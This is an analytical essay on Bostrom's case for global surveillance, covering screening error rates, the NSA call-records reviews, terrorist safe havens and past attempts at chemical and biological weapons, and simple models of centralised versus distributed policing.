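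Bostrom suggests that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, the whole world could have it for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He offers $140 as a price that might be reached, without itemizing it. The world had about 7.7 billion people in 2019, when he published the paper, so the total would have been $1.08 trillion. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world GDP in 2019 at $88.5 trillion at market exchange rates and $140.6 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The total is 1.2 per cent of the lower figure and 0.8 per cent of the higher one, so his claim was true only at purchasing power parity.

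With 8.2 billion people, the system would now cost $1.15 trillion. That is 0.9 per cent of the $126.3 trillion the IMF projects for world GDP in 2026 at market rates, and 0.5 per cent at purchasing power parity, so the claim now holds on either measure. Market rates are the better measure here, since cameras and chips sell at world prices. Part of the improvement comes from inflation, which raises GDP in dollars but would also raise the cost of the system. In a poor country with output of $700 per person, the average cost of $140 per person would be a fifth of output, and somebody else would probably have to pay.

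Bostrom adds that the system might save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes, which would reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. This assumes that the system works as he describes.

### Finding one plotter in a million

Bostrom's guess that one person in a million would use a doomsday weapon implies 8,200 plotters among 8.2 billion people. A screening test that caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would find 8,118 plotters and miss 82. It would also flag about 8.2 million innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a plotter. Even this low error rate produces mostly false alarms because innocent people outnumber plotters a million to one. The test's accuracy rates are invented and probably generous, since nobody can measure how well a test detects a crime that has never happened.

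Bostrom expects that once easy nukes had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the rate in the example, and governments would still jail some 820,000 innocent people. He mentions milder measures, such as barring weak suspects from buying dangerous materials, or making only people on a watch list wear the tags. Tagging everyone on a list of that size would cost about $116 million a year, but the 82 plotters not on it would go unwatched.

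Follow-up checks can reduce the false alarms even if the first test is no better. The table assumes that each check catches 99 per cent of the plotters who reach it, and that the checks' errors are independent.

| Screening | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter caught | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 0.1% false alarms | 8.2 million | 1,010 | 82 |
| One check, 0.01% false alarms | 820,000 | 101 | 82 |
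| 0.1% check, then one that clears 90% of innocent people | 820,000 | 102 | 163 |
| 0.1% check, then one that clears 99.9% of innocent people | 8,200 | 1 | 163 |

A follow-up check that clears nine in ten innocent people is therefore enough to reach Bostrom's ratio. But it also gives plotters another chance to escape detection, so the number missed doubles. In practice, the check would also repeat some of the software's mistakes. A hobbyist with a home laboratory may look suspicious to the officer for the same reasons as to the software, and a plotter with a good cover story may fool both. New evidence, such as a visit to the laboratory, helps more than reviewing the same video again.

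The table covers a single round of screening, but the Panopticon would screen people continuously. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people each day, it would raise 8.2 million false alarms a day, and the average person would set one off about every three years. An officer who spent ten minutes on each alarm could review 48 in an eight-hour shift, so the world would need about 170,000 officers working each day. That is feasible, but sending inspectors to 8.2 million places a day would be much harder. If panels of 100 citizens reviewed the alarms instead, everyone in the world would have to judge a clip about once every ten days.

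Constant surveillance also gives the police more than one chance to catch each plotter. If every day of preparation carried an independent 5 per cent chance of detection, only 0.6 per cent of plotters would remain undetected after 100 days. But the days are not independent, because a person who has learned to look harmless one day can probably do it again the next.

The harm done by missed plotters depends on the weapon. If each of 82 missed plotters killed 100,000 people, 8.2 million would die, far below Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion. If each had a contagious germ that could kill billions, a single release might pass that threshold. But plotters who escape detection may still fail. If each had a one in 100 chance of success, 82 misses would leave a 56 per cent chance of at least one success, whereas without surveillance a success would be practically certain. If each had only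 a one in 10,000 chance, the same surveillance would cut the chance of at least one success from 56 per cent to below 1 per cent. Surveillance would therefore give the most dependable protection while the weapon was still hard to make, and much less in the extreme cases that Bostrom uses to justify it.

### What bulk surveillance has found

No government has run anything like the Panopticon, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies, and it continued for years. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. If an official had reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism, analysts could look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped,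 one suspicious number would lead to more than a million others.

The contractor Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's telephone records programme in 2013. Officials defended the agency's surveillance with a list of 54 successes, 12 of which involved the telephone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified material, examined those 12 cases, and its chairman presented the findings to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). The Board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States, and none in which it had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have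 found anyway. Two of the Board's five members disagreed with parts of the analysis and with the recommendation to end the programme.

One of the best-known cases was a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States emailed him for advice about explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi and followed him, and he abandoned the plan after learning he was being watched. The telephone database gave investigators one new number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI already knew about. Investigators found Zazi by monitoring a known suspect, which did not require collecting everyone's phone records.

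New America's *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* reached a similar conclusion from public sources. The research organization examined what had started the investigations of 225 people linked to al-Qaeda or inspired by its ideology. The telephone records accounted for at most 1.8 per cent of the cases, or about four people. Surveillance of foreigners abroad accounted for 4.4 per cent, and NSA surveillance under an unidentified authority for 1.3 per cent. PBS reported that informants, community tips and targeted intelligence started 59.6 per cent. In 28 per cent, the public record did not show what had started the investigation. Even if the NSA had started all of those, its total share would have been a little over a third.

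Benjamin Wittes, editor of the legal website Lawfare, called the study fatally flawed. In *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report* (2014), he objected that the study looked for the work of a foreign intelligence agency in criminal cases against Americans and US residents, although a successful operation abroad might never lead to an American trial. The study also counted only how investigations began, although information can be valuable later, for example in finding out whether a bomber has accomplices still at large. And 24 of the 105 incidents happened before 2006, when the telephone programme took its later legal form.

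These objections seriously weaken the figure for foreign surveillance. They offer less support for the telephone programme, because the Board saw classified evidence, looked for ways the programme had helped at every stage of an investigation, and still found little.

Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, which let the NSA obtain records only of a suspect's contacts and their contacts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program* (2020) found that 14 court orders in 2018 still produced more than 434 million records, including duplicates, involving 19 million telephone numbers. Over four years the records contributed to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led the FBI to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led to a foreign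 intelligence investigation. The NSA suspended the collection in early 2019, after repeated errors in the data, and deleted the records.

This is good evidence that records of who called whom added little to ordinary detective work, but weaker evidence about the Panopticon, which would observe what people do as well as whom they know. Call records are especially unsuited to finding lone plotters, who have no accomplices to call. None of these reviews measured how many plotters the authorities missed, so they cannot provide the detection rate needed for the calculation. They do give reason to distrust official claims about surveillance until outsiders have checked the cases.

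### What AI has changed by 2026

The telephone programme left out conversations, and no agency could have hired enough people to listen to them all. AI models can now transcribe and summarize speech and describe what happens in a video, so software can do much of the interpretation that Bostrom's design requires. The cost is falling too. If the price of interpreting video fell five- to tenfold per year, as Gundlach and colleagues found for other AI tasks, AI that cost ten times too much would become affordable within a year and a half. But $140 a year is only 1.6 cents per person per hour, which must also cover devices, data transmission, storage and staff.

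AI could also make follow-up checks cheaper, for example by comparing a suspicious clip with the person's job and recent purchases before an officer sees it. This would help least if the model that flagged the clip also did the follow-up check, because it would tend to repeat its own mistakes.

AI companies already monitor people on a limited scale. Anthropic's five reports of biological work with potential weapons applications came from monitoring how people used its models, but they do not show how many dangerous users the company missed or how many harmless ones it investigated. Beginners in the study by Zhang and colleagues easily got sensitive biological information, which suggests that safeguards on mid-2025 models let a great deal through, although blocking an answer is a different task from identifying a plotter.

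AI may also remove some of the clues that investigators rely on. Zazi exposed himself by asking another person for technical help. A plotter can now put such questions to an open-weight model on a private computer, leaving no email to intercept. Informants and community tips, together with targeted intelligence, started most of the investigations in New America's count, but informants and tips depend on plotters talking to other people. If AI lets plotters do without accomplices, the traditional methods will become less effective, and the Panopticon's cameras would have an advantage over any system that monitors only messages and records.

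### Building the system before the danger appears

People who dislike mass surveillance might accept it in principle but want to wait until a specific danger appears. Bostrom objects that the warning could be far shorter than the years needed to build a reliable system and win political support for it. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction.

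Faster research would make the problem worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people and institutions would not speed up to match. At that rate, a surveillance system that took eight years to build would be finished after 80 years' worth of invention. The paper cites Robert F. Kennedy's view that the American government would have chosen a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if forced to decide within 24 hours.

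Bostrom's compromise is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Barnett and Scher's similar proposal for AI, the "Off Switch," would have governments build the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development before they had the political will to use them. Their version is easier to reconcile with privacy because it would concentrate on specialized chips and large computing projects. Bostrom's Panopticon would have to watch people because it is meant for cases where the dangerous materials are already everywhere.

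Nobody could be sure that a system on standby was reliable until it had faced real plotters. It would also need instructions about what to look for, and nobody can write those for a weapon that has not been invented. The best argument for setting up the system early is that, with cameras and staff already in place, a government could update the software quickly after a discovery. But the people who wrote the update, and probably the officers who reviewed the alarms, would have to learn what the preparations looked like, so the secret would spread further.

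Bostrom accepts that such a system could make oppression more likely, since a later government could switch it on. He also suggests it might make oppression less likely, if a careful system built in calm times took the place of a worse one built in a panic. This is plausible only if the careful system's safeguards would survive the panic.

### Designs meant to limit abuse

Bostrom calls one possible safeguard "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information needed for that decision. For example, a tag could analyse video on the device itself and send an alert only when it detected one of a short list of forbidden acts. The recording would stay encrypted until a court, the police and a privacy regulator had each supplied part of the key. Bostrom sees no fundamental barrier to a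 system that works well and is fairly hard to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. Even a sound design could have hidden faults, or others could copy it without its safeguards.

Nielsen has a more ambitious goal, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, backed by mathematical proof where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He presents the idea as an alternative to provably safe AI, which he thinks would help only if well-meaning people built all the powerful systems.

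Nielsen finds it encouraging that so few people have tried to design surveillance this way. Most existing systems serve the authorities that run them, have little outside oversight, and seldom divide the work among parties with different motives, so he expects that some of the worst abuses would be easy to reduce. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know, although he doesn't recommend them as models. He cites the messaging app Signal as an example of what people can build when they really try to put users first. But Signal protects its users by keeping their messages from everyone else, while a surveillance system must sometimes reveal what people are doing. He has not yet proposed a design that can do this and still protect people as Signal does.

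The Board found no significant intentional misuse of the records from the American telephone programme, and attributed the violations it did find to the programme's complexity and vast scope. But Medine told Congress that rules on how officials use such records cannot fully remove the harm of collecting them, because people who expect the government to know whom they call may avoid contacting journalists or advocacy groups. Locking a tag's recordings would reduce this fear only if people believed the recordings would stay locked.

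Privacy safeguards also affect how many plotters get away. If a court, the police and a regulator all had to approve opening a recording, and each wrongly refused 1 per cent of genuine alerts, about 240 of the 8,118 plotters caught by the first check would go free, in addition to the 82 it missed. Requiring approval from only two of the three would cut that number to two or three, provided the three made their mistakes independently, but a government could then spy on anyone by controlling just two of them.

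## What terrorist safe havens show

Even a good surveillance system covers only the territory of the state that runs it, so Bostrom likens a lax state to a failed state that shelters terrorists. Researchers have debated such havens since 2001, and most of their evidence suggests that terrorist groups gain more from a government that protects them or leaves them alone than from having no government at all.

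### What a haven supplies

Arsenault and Bacon (2014), in *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens*, define a haven as a place where a group can train, recruit, raise money and communicate with little fear of being stopped. This excludes apartments where a cell hides in constant fear of discovery. It also excludes places where the group regularly carries out attacks, because attacks attract the soldiers and police it wants to avoid.

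The main benefit of a haven is time, because a group that would otherwise spend much of its effort hiding can choose when to attack and can recover after a defeat. Arsenault and Bacon, in *Eliminating terrorist safe havens*, credit havens with helping the Red Army Faction to terrorize West Germany for nearly three decades, although it had only a few dozen members at any one time. Members in a haven can also meet face to face, which builds trust, and leaders can control money and plans more closely. Arsenault and Bacon add that no video can fully replace training in person, and that online messages make a group easier to infiltrate.

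At least 39 of the 58 groups then on the American list of foreign terrorist organizations had a haven. This does not prove that havens made them dangerous, since a strong group is also better able to win and keep a haven.

Al-Qaeda used its Afghan camps to select and train recruits for the attacks of 11 September 2001, but this haven could not provide everything the plotters needed. *Why Terrorists Do Not Need Territory* quotes Paul Pillar, a former American intelligence officer, who thought the most important preparations took place in German apartments, Spanish hotel rooms and American flight schools. The plotters went to a rich, open country to learn to fly airliners.

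### Why "ungoverned" is a disputed word

After 2001, American officials often said the danger came from "ungoverned spaces". Lamb's report for the US Defense Department, *Ungoverned Areas and Threats from Safe Havens*, found that few such places exist, because local authorities usually emerge where the state breaks down. In *Thoughts on the Nature and Consequences of Ungoverned Spaces*, Taylor (2016) writes that these areas may lack a government but still have governance. He adds that terrorists seldom create them, and that more often people who have suffered under a bad government make themselves ungovernable. An August 2014 briefing, *The link between ‘ungoverned spaces’ and terrorism*, points out that the concept also doesn't explain why terrorism does not flourish in most weak states.

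The dispute matters because a terrorist group can't simply move into a place that has local rulers. Simons and Tucker (2007), in *The Misleading Problem of Failed States*, argue that strangers find it much harder to stay anonymous outside the West, where neighbours, servants and herders want to know who they are. In 1999, Pakistani troops climbed to 16,000 feet near Kargil to surprise the Indian army, but shepherds spotted them. A terrorist group in such a region needs hosts, and hosts who protect it only for money may hand it over to someone who pays more.

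Al-Qaeda struggled to operate in Somalia in the 1990s. *Why Terrorists Do Not Need Territory* describes how al-Qaeda members there paid extortion money to bandits and complained about the water, communications and food. Stronger local militants quarrelled with them, and Ethiopia sent troops across the border. Afghanistan suited al-Qaeda better because it had a government. A 2006 West Point study cited in the same article concluded that the Taliban state's sovereignty helped shield al-Qaeda's camps from Western attack. This supports Bostrom's worry about independent states, but not his use of a failed state as the example.

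### Whether failed states produce more terrorism

The best statistical evidence for concern comes from Piazza's *Incubators of Terror* (2008), which analysed 197 countries from 1973 to 2003. He found that states with chronic failures were more likely to host groups that attacked across borders, to have citizens who committed such attacks, and to be attacked by foreign terrorists.

Simons and Tucker use simpler counts and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Only one of the 19 hijackers of 11 September came from a state that had ever failed (Lebanon). Of 312 foreign fighters captured in Iraq between April and October 2005, one was from Somalia and three were from Lebanon. In 2004, only 13 per cent of the terrorist entities on a US Treasury list operated in failed states. They suggest that fighters in a collapsed state find plenty of demand for their skills at home, and may lack the passports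 and experience to operate unnoticed in a rich country.

Both findings can be true, because Piazza compares how often states have a terrorism problem, while Simons and Tucker measure what share of terrorism comes from failed states. If failed states held 5 per cent of the world's people and 13 per cent of its terrorist organizations, most organizations would be elsewhere, but failed states would still have almost three times as many per person as other countries. A terrorist's nationality is also weak evidence of where havens are. Most of the 11 September hijackers were Saudis, but they had trained in Afghanistan.

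Piazza's association between state failure and terrorism does not prove that failure attracts terrorists, because civil war can cause both. Crenshaw similarly argues that civil conflicts may give plotters a sanctuary but also draw in foreign fighters and inspire people who never leave home. Kosárová found no direct causal relation between failed states and terrorism, and proposes studying havens separately from state failure. For the vulnerable world argument, the larger problem is that attacks across borders include many small raids on neighbours. A state could host dozens of groups that carry out such raids without hosting any that could attempt something worse.

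### The hotel room in Hoboken

In January 2015, Zenko and Wolf questioned in *Challenging the Terrorist Safe Haven Myth* whether attacks on the United States require a foreign haven. They examined jihadist plots against the American homeland since 2001. *Why Terrorists Do Not Need Territory* gives their count as 63 plots or attacks, with half the perpetrators based in the United States and around 20 per cent in the United Kingdom. Every successful attack was homegrown. In a companion article, they wrote that a hotel room in Hoboken, New Jersey, could be as much of a haven as "a hut in Helmand", a province of Afghanistan.

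They also counted 335 Americans killed by terrorism worldwide since the 11 September attacks. Jihadists had killed 17 of them in the United States, and most of the others died abroad. The two deadliest countries were Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States had gone to war partly to destroy havens.

Hochberg (2015), in *What's in a Safe Haven?*, accepted that American leaders had exaggerated the danger, but thought the comparison with Hoboken was wrong. A cell in New Jersey has to fear the police every day, because the United States is willing and able to arrest its members. Poplin (2015), in *Safe Havens Still Matter*, objected that groups in havens also help people who never visit one. He distinguished attacks that a group directs, attacks by networks of returned fighters, and attacks by people merely inspired by the group's propaganda, much of which comes from havens.

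Where a plotter lives is therefore a poor measure of what a haven contributed. Zazi, the New York subway plotter, lived in the United States but had trained with al-Qaeda in Pakistan. Two of the four 2005 London bombers had also visited Pakistan and probably trained there, although Simons and Tucker cite the attack as one that needed no haven.

The count of 63 also has a selection problem. It covers years in which American forces were bombing the havens, and Poplin attributes the rarity of large directed attacks partly to this pressure. If he is right, the low number from abroad doesn't show what havens would produce if left alone. A plot that ends with an air strike in Pakistan may also leave no public trace, whereas an arrest in New Jersey leads to a trial. Zenko and Wolf acknowledge that public records on plots are scarce. Because most research had concentrated on successful attacks, Dahl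 (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, collected 176 thwarted or failed plots against American targets over 25 years, but his method can find only the failures that somebody reported.

Counting all plots equally also hides differences in scale. The attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people, about 175 times as many as all the jihadist attacks inside the United States in the following 13 years. In November 2015, ten months after Zenko and Wolf wrote, Islamic State attackers killed 130 people in Paris. Several had fought or trained in Syria. Homegrown attackers were more common, but groups with a haven carried out the deadliest attacks, and the vulnerable world argument is about extreme harm.

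A haven does not guarantee such an attack either. Cafarella, Forrest and Aubin (2017) cite a 2016 plot against New York as evidence that Islamic State was using Afghanistan and Pakistan to plan attacks on the United States. The plotters, who were in Pakistan, Canada and the Philippines, failed because someone they trusted was an undercover FBI agent.

### Host will and host capability

Arsenault and Bacon ask whether the host government is willing to remove each group and whether it would be able to, instead of relying on the single idea of a lawless area. They use Pakistan as their example because in 2014 it contained all three combinations of will and ability that produce a haven. They judge the government's will by the attitude of the army, which made the decisions.

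| | Host able to remove the group | Host unable to remove the group |
|---|---|---|
| Host unwilling | Government-sponsored haven: Afghan Taliban, Haqqani Network | Government-enabled haven: Lashkar-e-Tayyiba |
| Host willing | No haven | Contested haven: Pakistani Taliban |

Pakistan's army could have driven out the Afghan Taliban and their allies in the Haqqani Network, but it let them stay because it wanted influence in Afghanistan. It opposed the Pakistani Taliban, who were fighting the Pakistani state, but could not fully dislodge them from the tribal areas. Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, which killed more than 160 people in Mumbai in 2008, was useful to the army against India. By 2014 it was also too strong to remove easily. It had a 200-acre headquarters outside Lahore, ran schools and ambulances, and recruited from the same districts as the army.

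A government can allow a haven simply by ignoring it, but removing one can take years of work by soldiers, police and courts. Pakistan's government once sponsored Lashkar-e-Tayyiba's haven, but the army let the group grow until it could no longer remove the group. This supports Bostrom's view that waiting is dangerous.

Outside pressure can persuade a government to stop sheltering a terrorist group, but the group may then move to another country. In *Testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, Sageman (2009) said that al-Qaeda had sanctuary in Sudan from 1992 until the government expelled it in 1996, and that it developed its strategy of attacking the West while there. It then went to Afghanistan. It had somewhere else to go because the world has many states, which is the weakness that the case against fragmentation predicts. However, the political scientist David Carter has found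 that a state's protection can also make a group easier for its enemies to destroy.

Force has a worse record than pressure. Hochberg notes that Iraq had no al-Qaeda affiliate in 2002 but had one after the American invasion, and that 14 years of war left parts of Afghanistan with no authority able to keep terrorists out. A world government that invaded every lax territory might face the same difficulty, because conquering a place does not ensure that it will be well policed.

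The typology also shows a weakness in Bostrom's comparison. Pakistan's army tolerated Lashkar-e-Tayyiba because the group attacked Indians and left Pakistan alone. Simons and Tucker describe how Mauritania's government, by contrast, watched Islamists closely because they threatened its survival. Governments are much more willing to act against threats to themselves, and a germ that could kill billions of people would threaten the government sheltering the group as much as anyone else, so the usual reason for sheltering terrorists would disappear.

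A state that refused to adopt mass surveillance would not really fit the typology. Arsenault and Bacon ask whether a government will act against a group it knows about, and such a state would presumably raid any laboratory it knew was making a doomsday germ. It just wouldn't search everyone's home for laboratories it didn't know about. That could be just as dangerous if the germ were easy enough to make, but the state would be failing to detect attackers rather than trying to protect them. The history of sponsored havens is therefore little evidence of how often governments would refuse mass surveillance.

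### Afghanistan, the Sahel and Islamic State's branches

Five years after American forces left Afghanistan, neither side of the debate about the terrorist threat there has been entirely right. When the forces left in 2021, the director of the FBI warned that terrorists would have a chance to rebuild in the country. The Quincy Institute, which favours military restraint, replied that this fear came from the trauma of 11 September.

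The United Nations team that monitors sanctions on the Taliban published its seventeenth report on 3 December 2026. According to one government cited in Afghan Paper's *شورای امنیت* (2026), al-Qaeda has at most 100 members in Afghanistan, 15 of them Arabs, and the Taliban have made them stay in their homes. The Pakistani Taliban (TTP) have between 6,000 and 7,000 fighters there. The Afghan Taliban give the TTP money and arms, and TTP attacks on Pakistan have reached their highest level since spring 2022. Mahmood's *UNSC report details Kabul-TTP nexus* (2026), published in a Pakistani newspaper, adds that the group has received training in Farah province and is trying to acquire drones. Rahmati's *UN Report Finds Al-Qaeda and Other Militant Groups Afghanistan* (2026) reports that 250 members of the Turkistan Islamic Party, which is hostile to China, have joined the Taliban's police.

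The Taliban treat Islamic State as an enemy. Pajhwok Afghan News' *UN* (2026) reports the monitors' finding that the Taliban firmly control the country and limit Islamic State's activities. But Radio Pakistan's *UN expresses concerns over growing terrorist activities in Afghanistan* (2026) cites a UN counter-terrorism official who warned in November that Islamic State was trying to put more pressure on the Taliban and planning attacks across the border. The same government therefore supports one group, confines another and fights a third, which is good evidence for judging havens group by group, as Arsenault and Bacon recommend.

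Much of this information comes from governments with an interest in the dispute. Pakistan told the Security Council in August that several groups had havens in Afghanistan, according to Pakistan Link's *Islamabad Raises Afghan Terrorism Concerns at UN Security Council* (2026). The Taliban have repeatedly rejected Pakistan's accusations. They also rejected the December report, according to Afghan Islamic Press' *Afghanistan rejects report of UN Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026). But Afghan Paper reports that no UN member state supported the Taliban's claim that Islamic State is the only terrorist group in the country.

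Since 2021, the Afghan haven has done most of its damage in Pakistan. The Afghan Taliban's support for the Pakistani Taliban (TTP) has led to fighting between the two countries, and Pakistan has nuclear weapons. For now, the risk of war between states may be a stronger reason to worry about havens than the chance that someone will build a doomsday weapon in one.

In the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, armed groups have also gained a great deal of territory without becoming a comparable danger to distant countries. In September 2025, al-Qaeda's branch in Mali began attacking the fuel convoys that supply Bamako, the capital, and the shortages closed the country's schools. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State fighters were by then contesting much of Mali, Burkina Faso and western Niger. Yet neither group's Sahel branch had carried out a large attack outside Africa by the end of that year. They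 were using their territory and thousands of fighters to fight for power locally.

Islamic State's branch in Somalia was much smaller but mattered more to the wider organization, because it passed money to other branches from bases in the mountains of Puntland. The amount of land a group holds is evidently a poor guide to the danger it poses elsewhere. During 2025, Puntland's forces captured most of the branch's bases with help from American air strikes.

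### Three attempts at weapons of mass harm

Few terrorist groups have seriously tried to build chemical or biological weapons. Three that did worked in very different places, so comparing them offers some evidence about which kind of place helps such efforts most.

Aum Shinrikyo operated in Japan, one of the best-governed countries. In 1989, the Tokyo authorities registered it as a religious corporation, which brought tax advantages and made officials reluctant to investigate it. The sect had about 10,000 Japanese members, a lot of money and several trained scientists. It bought chemicals through companies it owned and built a factory for the nerve agent sarin at its compound near Mount Fuji. In 1993 it bought a remote sheep station in Australia, where investigators later found signs that it had tested sarin on sheep. When the sect killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in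 June 1994, the police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. Nine months later, Aum killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway and injured thousands. Its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed.

Al-Qaeda operated in Afghanistan under a friendly government for about five years before the American invasion. It tested crude poisons on dogs, and in 1999 it began planning an anthrax programme. Afghanistan had few scientists, so al-Qaeda had to look for them abroad. It approached a Pakistani microbiologist and later recruited Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a science degree from California, who worked for some months in a laboratory near Kandahar. Investigators found no evidence that he obtained a strain capable of killing people. The invasion ended the work in late 2001.

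Islamic State had more than a haven. From June 2014 to July 2017 it ruled Mosul, a city of over a million people with university laboratories, workshops and Iraqi specialists. It made sulphur mustard, a blistering agent used in the First World War, and fired it along with chlorine at opponents in Iraq and Syria. These weapons injured many people but killed far fewer than its guns and bombs. Because the group's location was known, the United States and its allies could bomb its facilities, and they killed or captured several of its weapons experts. Mosul's hospitals also had radiotherapy machines containing highly radioactive cobalt, which the group apparently never used.

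Three cases cannot settle how much safe havens help, because the groups differed in wealth, skill and aims as well as location. Aum had no territory of its own but produced the deadliest single attack of the three programmes. Al-Qaeda had the most typical haven and achieved the least, and Islamic State did better once it controlled a modern city. This pattern suggests that time and safety were not enough without chemicals, equipment and trained people, all of which were easier to find in Japan than in Kandahar. None of the three came close to Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and none produced a working biological weapon.

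Japan in the early 1990s is probably also a closer parallel to Bostrom's reluctant state than Somalia or Afghanistan. Its police were capable, and they raided Aum's compounds within two days of the subway attack. Officials had been slow to investigate the sect before then, mainly out of respect for religious freedom. Lamb's report notes that some highly governed societies have legal protections that give everybody freedom of action, including people who mean harm. Japan could act after the first sarin attacks and still prevent worse ones, but the raid would have come too late if the weapon had been a germ that needed only one release.

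### When a weapon needs little time or space

A haven helps most with long projects, because each extra month of work gives the police another chance to discover them. The table uses invented figures to compare three places where a group might try to make a weapon. The remote haven is safe but poorly equipped, so a group that escapes detection there has only a 5 per cent chance of making the weapon work, compared with 20 per cent in the two well-equipped states.

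| Place | Monthly chance of being caught | Success, two-year project | Success, one-month project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote haven | 1% | 3.9% | 5% |
| Well-equipped state with active police | 10% | 1.6% | 18% |
| Well-equipped state that seldom looks | 1% | 16% | 20% |

The remote haven is more than twice as good as the actively policed state for a two-year project, but less than a third as good for a one-month project, because the police then have little time to notice anything and equipment matters more. The well-equipped state where police seldom look is the best place for both. These results fit the three weapons programmes, but three cases are too few to test them.

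As weapons become quicker to make and need less room, territory should matter less to terrorists. Somebody who needs only a spare room and a few weeks has no reason to travel to Helmand, and the journey might attract attention. The places of most concern would be countries with good laboratories, reliable deliveries and strong privacy protections, most of which are prosperous democracies. Other states would find them much harder to coerce than Afghanistan or Sudan.

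The table also shows that one state's lax policing may add little to the danger from a weapon that can be built quickly. An attacker with a one-month project has an 18 per cent chance of success under ordinary active policing and a 20 per cent chance in the state that seldom looks. The lax state becomes a serious gap only if the others police far better than any state does now. If they caught 99 per cent of one-month projects, an attacker's chance there would fall to 0.2 per cent, about a hundredth of the chance in the lax state. Bostrom's comparison with a terrorist haven would then be apt, and the total risk would depend on how many attackers lived in the lax state or could get there.

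## Whether one government would stop lone individuals better than many

A world government could close the gap that a lax state leaves, but so could separate states if they all policed well. Comparing one government with many that police equally well helps show what centralization itself would add.

### What changes with the number of governments

Suppose that each year 8.2 people, or one in a billion, are willing and able to release a germ that would devastate civilization. This figure and the others in the model are illustrative. If jurisdiction *i* contains *aᵢ* of these attackers and its police miss a share *mᵢ* of them, the expected number of successes worldwide is

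λ = a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + a₃m₃ + …

and the chance of at least one success is again 1 − e^(−λ). One government that caught 99 per cent of attackers would miss 0.082 a year on average. A hundred states of equal size that each caught 99 per cent would each miss 0.00082, which adds up to the same total.

| Illustrative world | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One government catches 99% | 0.082 | 8% |
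| A hundred equal states each catch 99% | 0.082 | 8% |
| A state with 1% of the world's people catches nobody; the rest catch 99% | 0.163 | 15% |
| The same, and a tenth of the attackers elsewhere move to that state | 0.967 | 62% |
| One government catches 99%, but nobody at all in 5% of years | 0.488 | 12% |
| A hundred equal states do the same, each failing in different years | 0.488 | 38% |

The number of governments makes no difference if they all police equally well, but one small state that catches nobody lets through as many attackers as all the others together. The movement of attackers between states matters most. If a tenth of the attackers elsewhere go to the lax state, the yearly risk rises from 15 to 62 per cent.

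A single government can fail everywhere at once. A software fault, a strike or a political crisis might stop its police from catching anybody for a year. If that happened in one year out of 20, the risk of disaster would rise from 8 to 12 per cent. But a hundred states that each failed just as often, at different times, would face a risk of 38 per cent, because about five of them would be failing in a typical year. The single government would let through about eight attackers in a bad year, when one is enough for disaster, but it would work normally in the other years.

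The comparison reverses for weapons that must succeed several times to cause devastation. If devastation took five successes within a year, the single government would face a yearly risk of nearly 5 per cent and the hundred states a risk below 0.1 per cent. For this kind of failure, centralization is therefore better suited to a doomsday germ than to "easy nukes". In practice, separate states might also fail together, for example if they all bought their surveillance software from the same company.

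None of these worlds is safe for long. Even at a constant risk of 8 per cent a year, disaster becomes as likely as not within about eight and a half years. To keep the total risk over a century below 1 per cent, the police would have to miss fewer than one attacker in 80,000, whether they worked for one government or a hundred.

### The "delinquent" state

Bostrom compares a state that refuses to guard against the release of such a germ to a terrorist haven, and calls it "a delinquent member of the international community". He demands continuous surveillance and control of citizens "or whatever other mechanisms are necessary" to prevent misuse almost perfectly. Because he allows other mechanisms, a state that achieved the same reliability by guarding its laboratories and suppliers would not be delinquent, even if it put no one under surveillance.

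The reasoning is that a state pays for its own policing while most of the benefit goes to foreigners. In the model, a state with 820,000 people that stopped policing altogether would raise the yearly risk by about 0.07 percentage points. If a successful attack killed 15 per cent of people everywhere, this would mean about 90 more deaths a year on average in that state and about 920,000 worldwide. A government that cared only about its own citizens might decide that good policing was not worth the money or the loss of privacy.

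Larger states have much stronger selfish reasons to police. If a state with 82 million people did not police, it would raise the yearly risk by about 7 percentage points and could expect to lose roughly 880,000 of its own people a year. A government that still failed to act would have to doubt the danger, lack the means, or put its principles above survival. Indifference to foreigners would not explain letting so many of its own people die.

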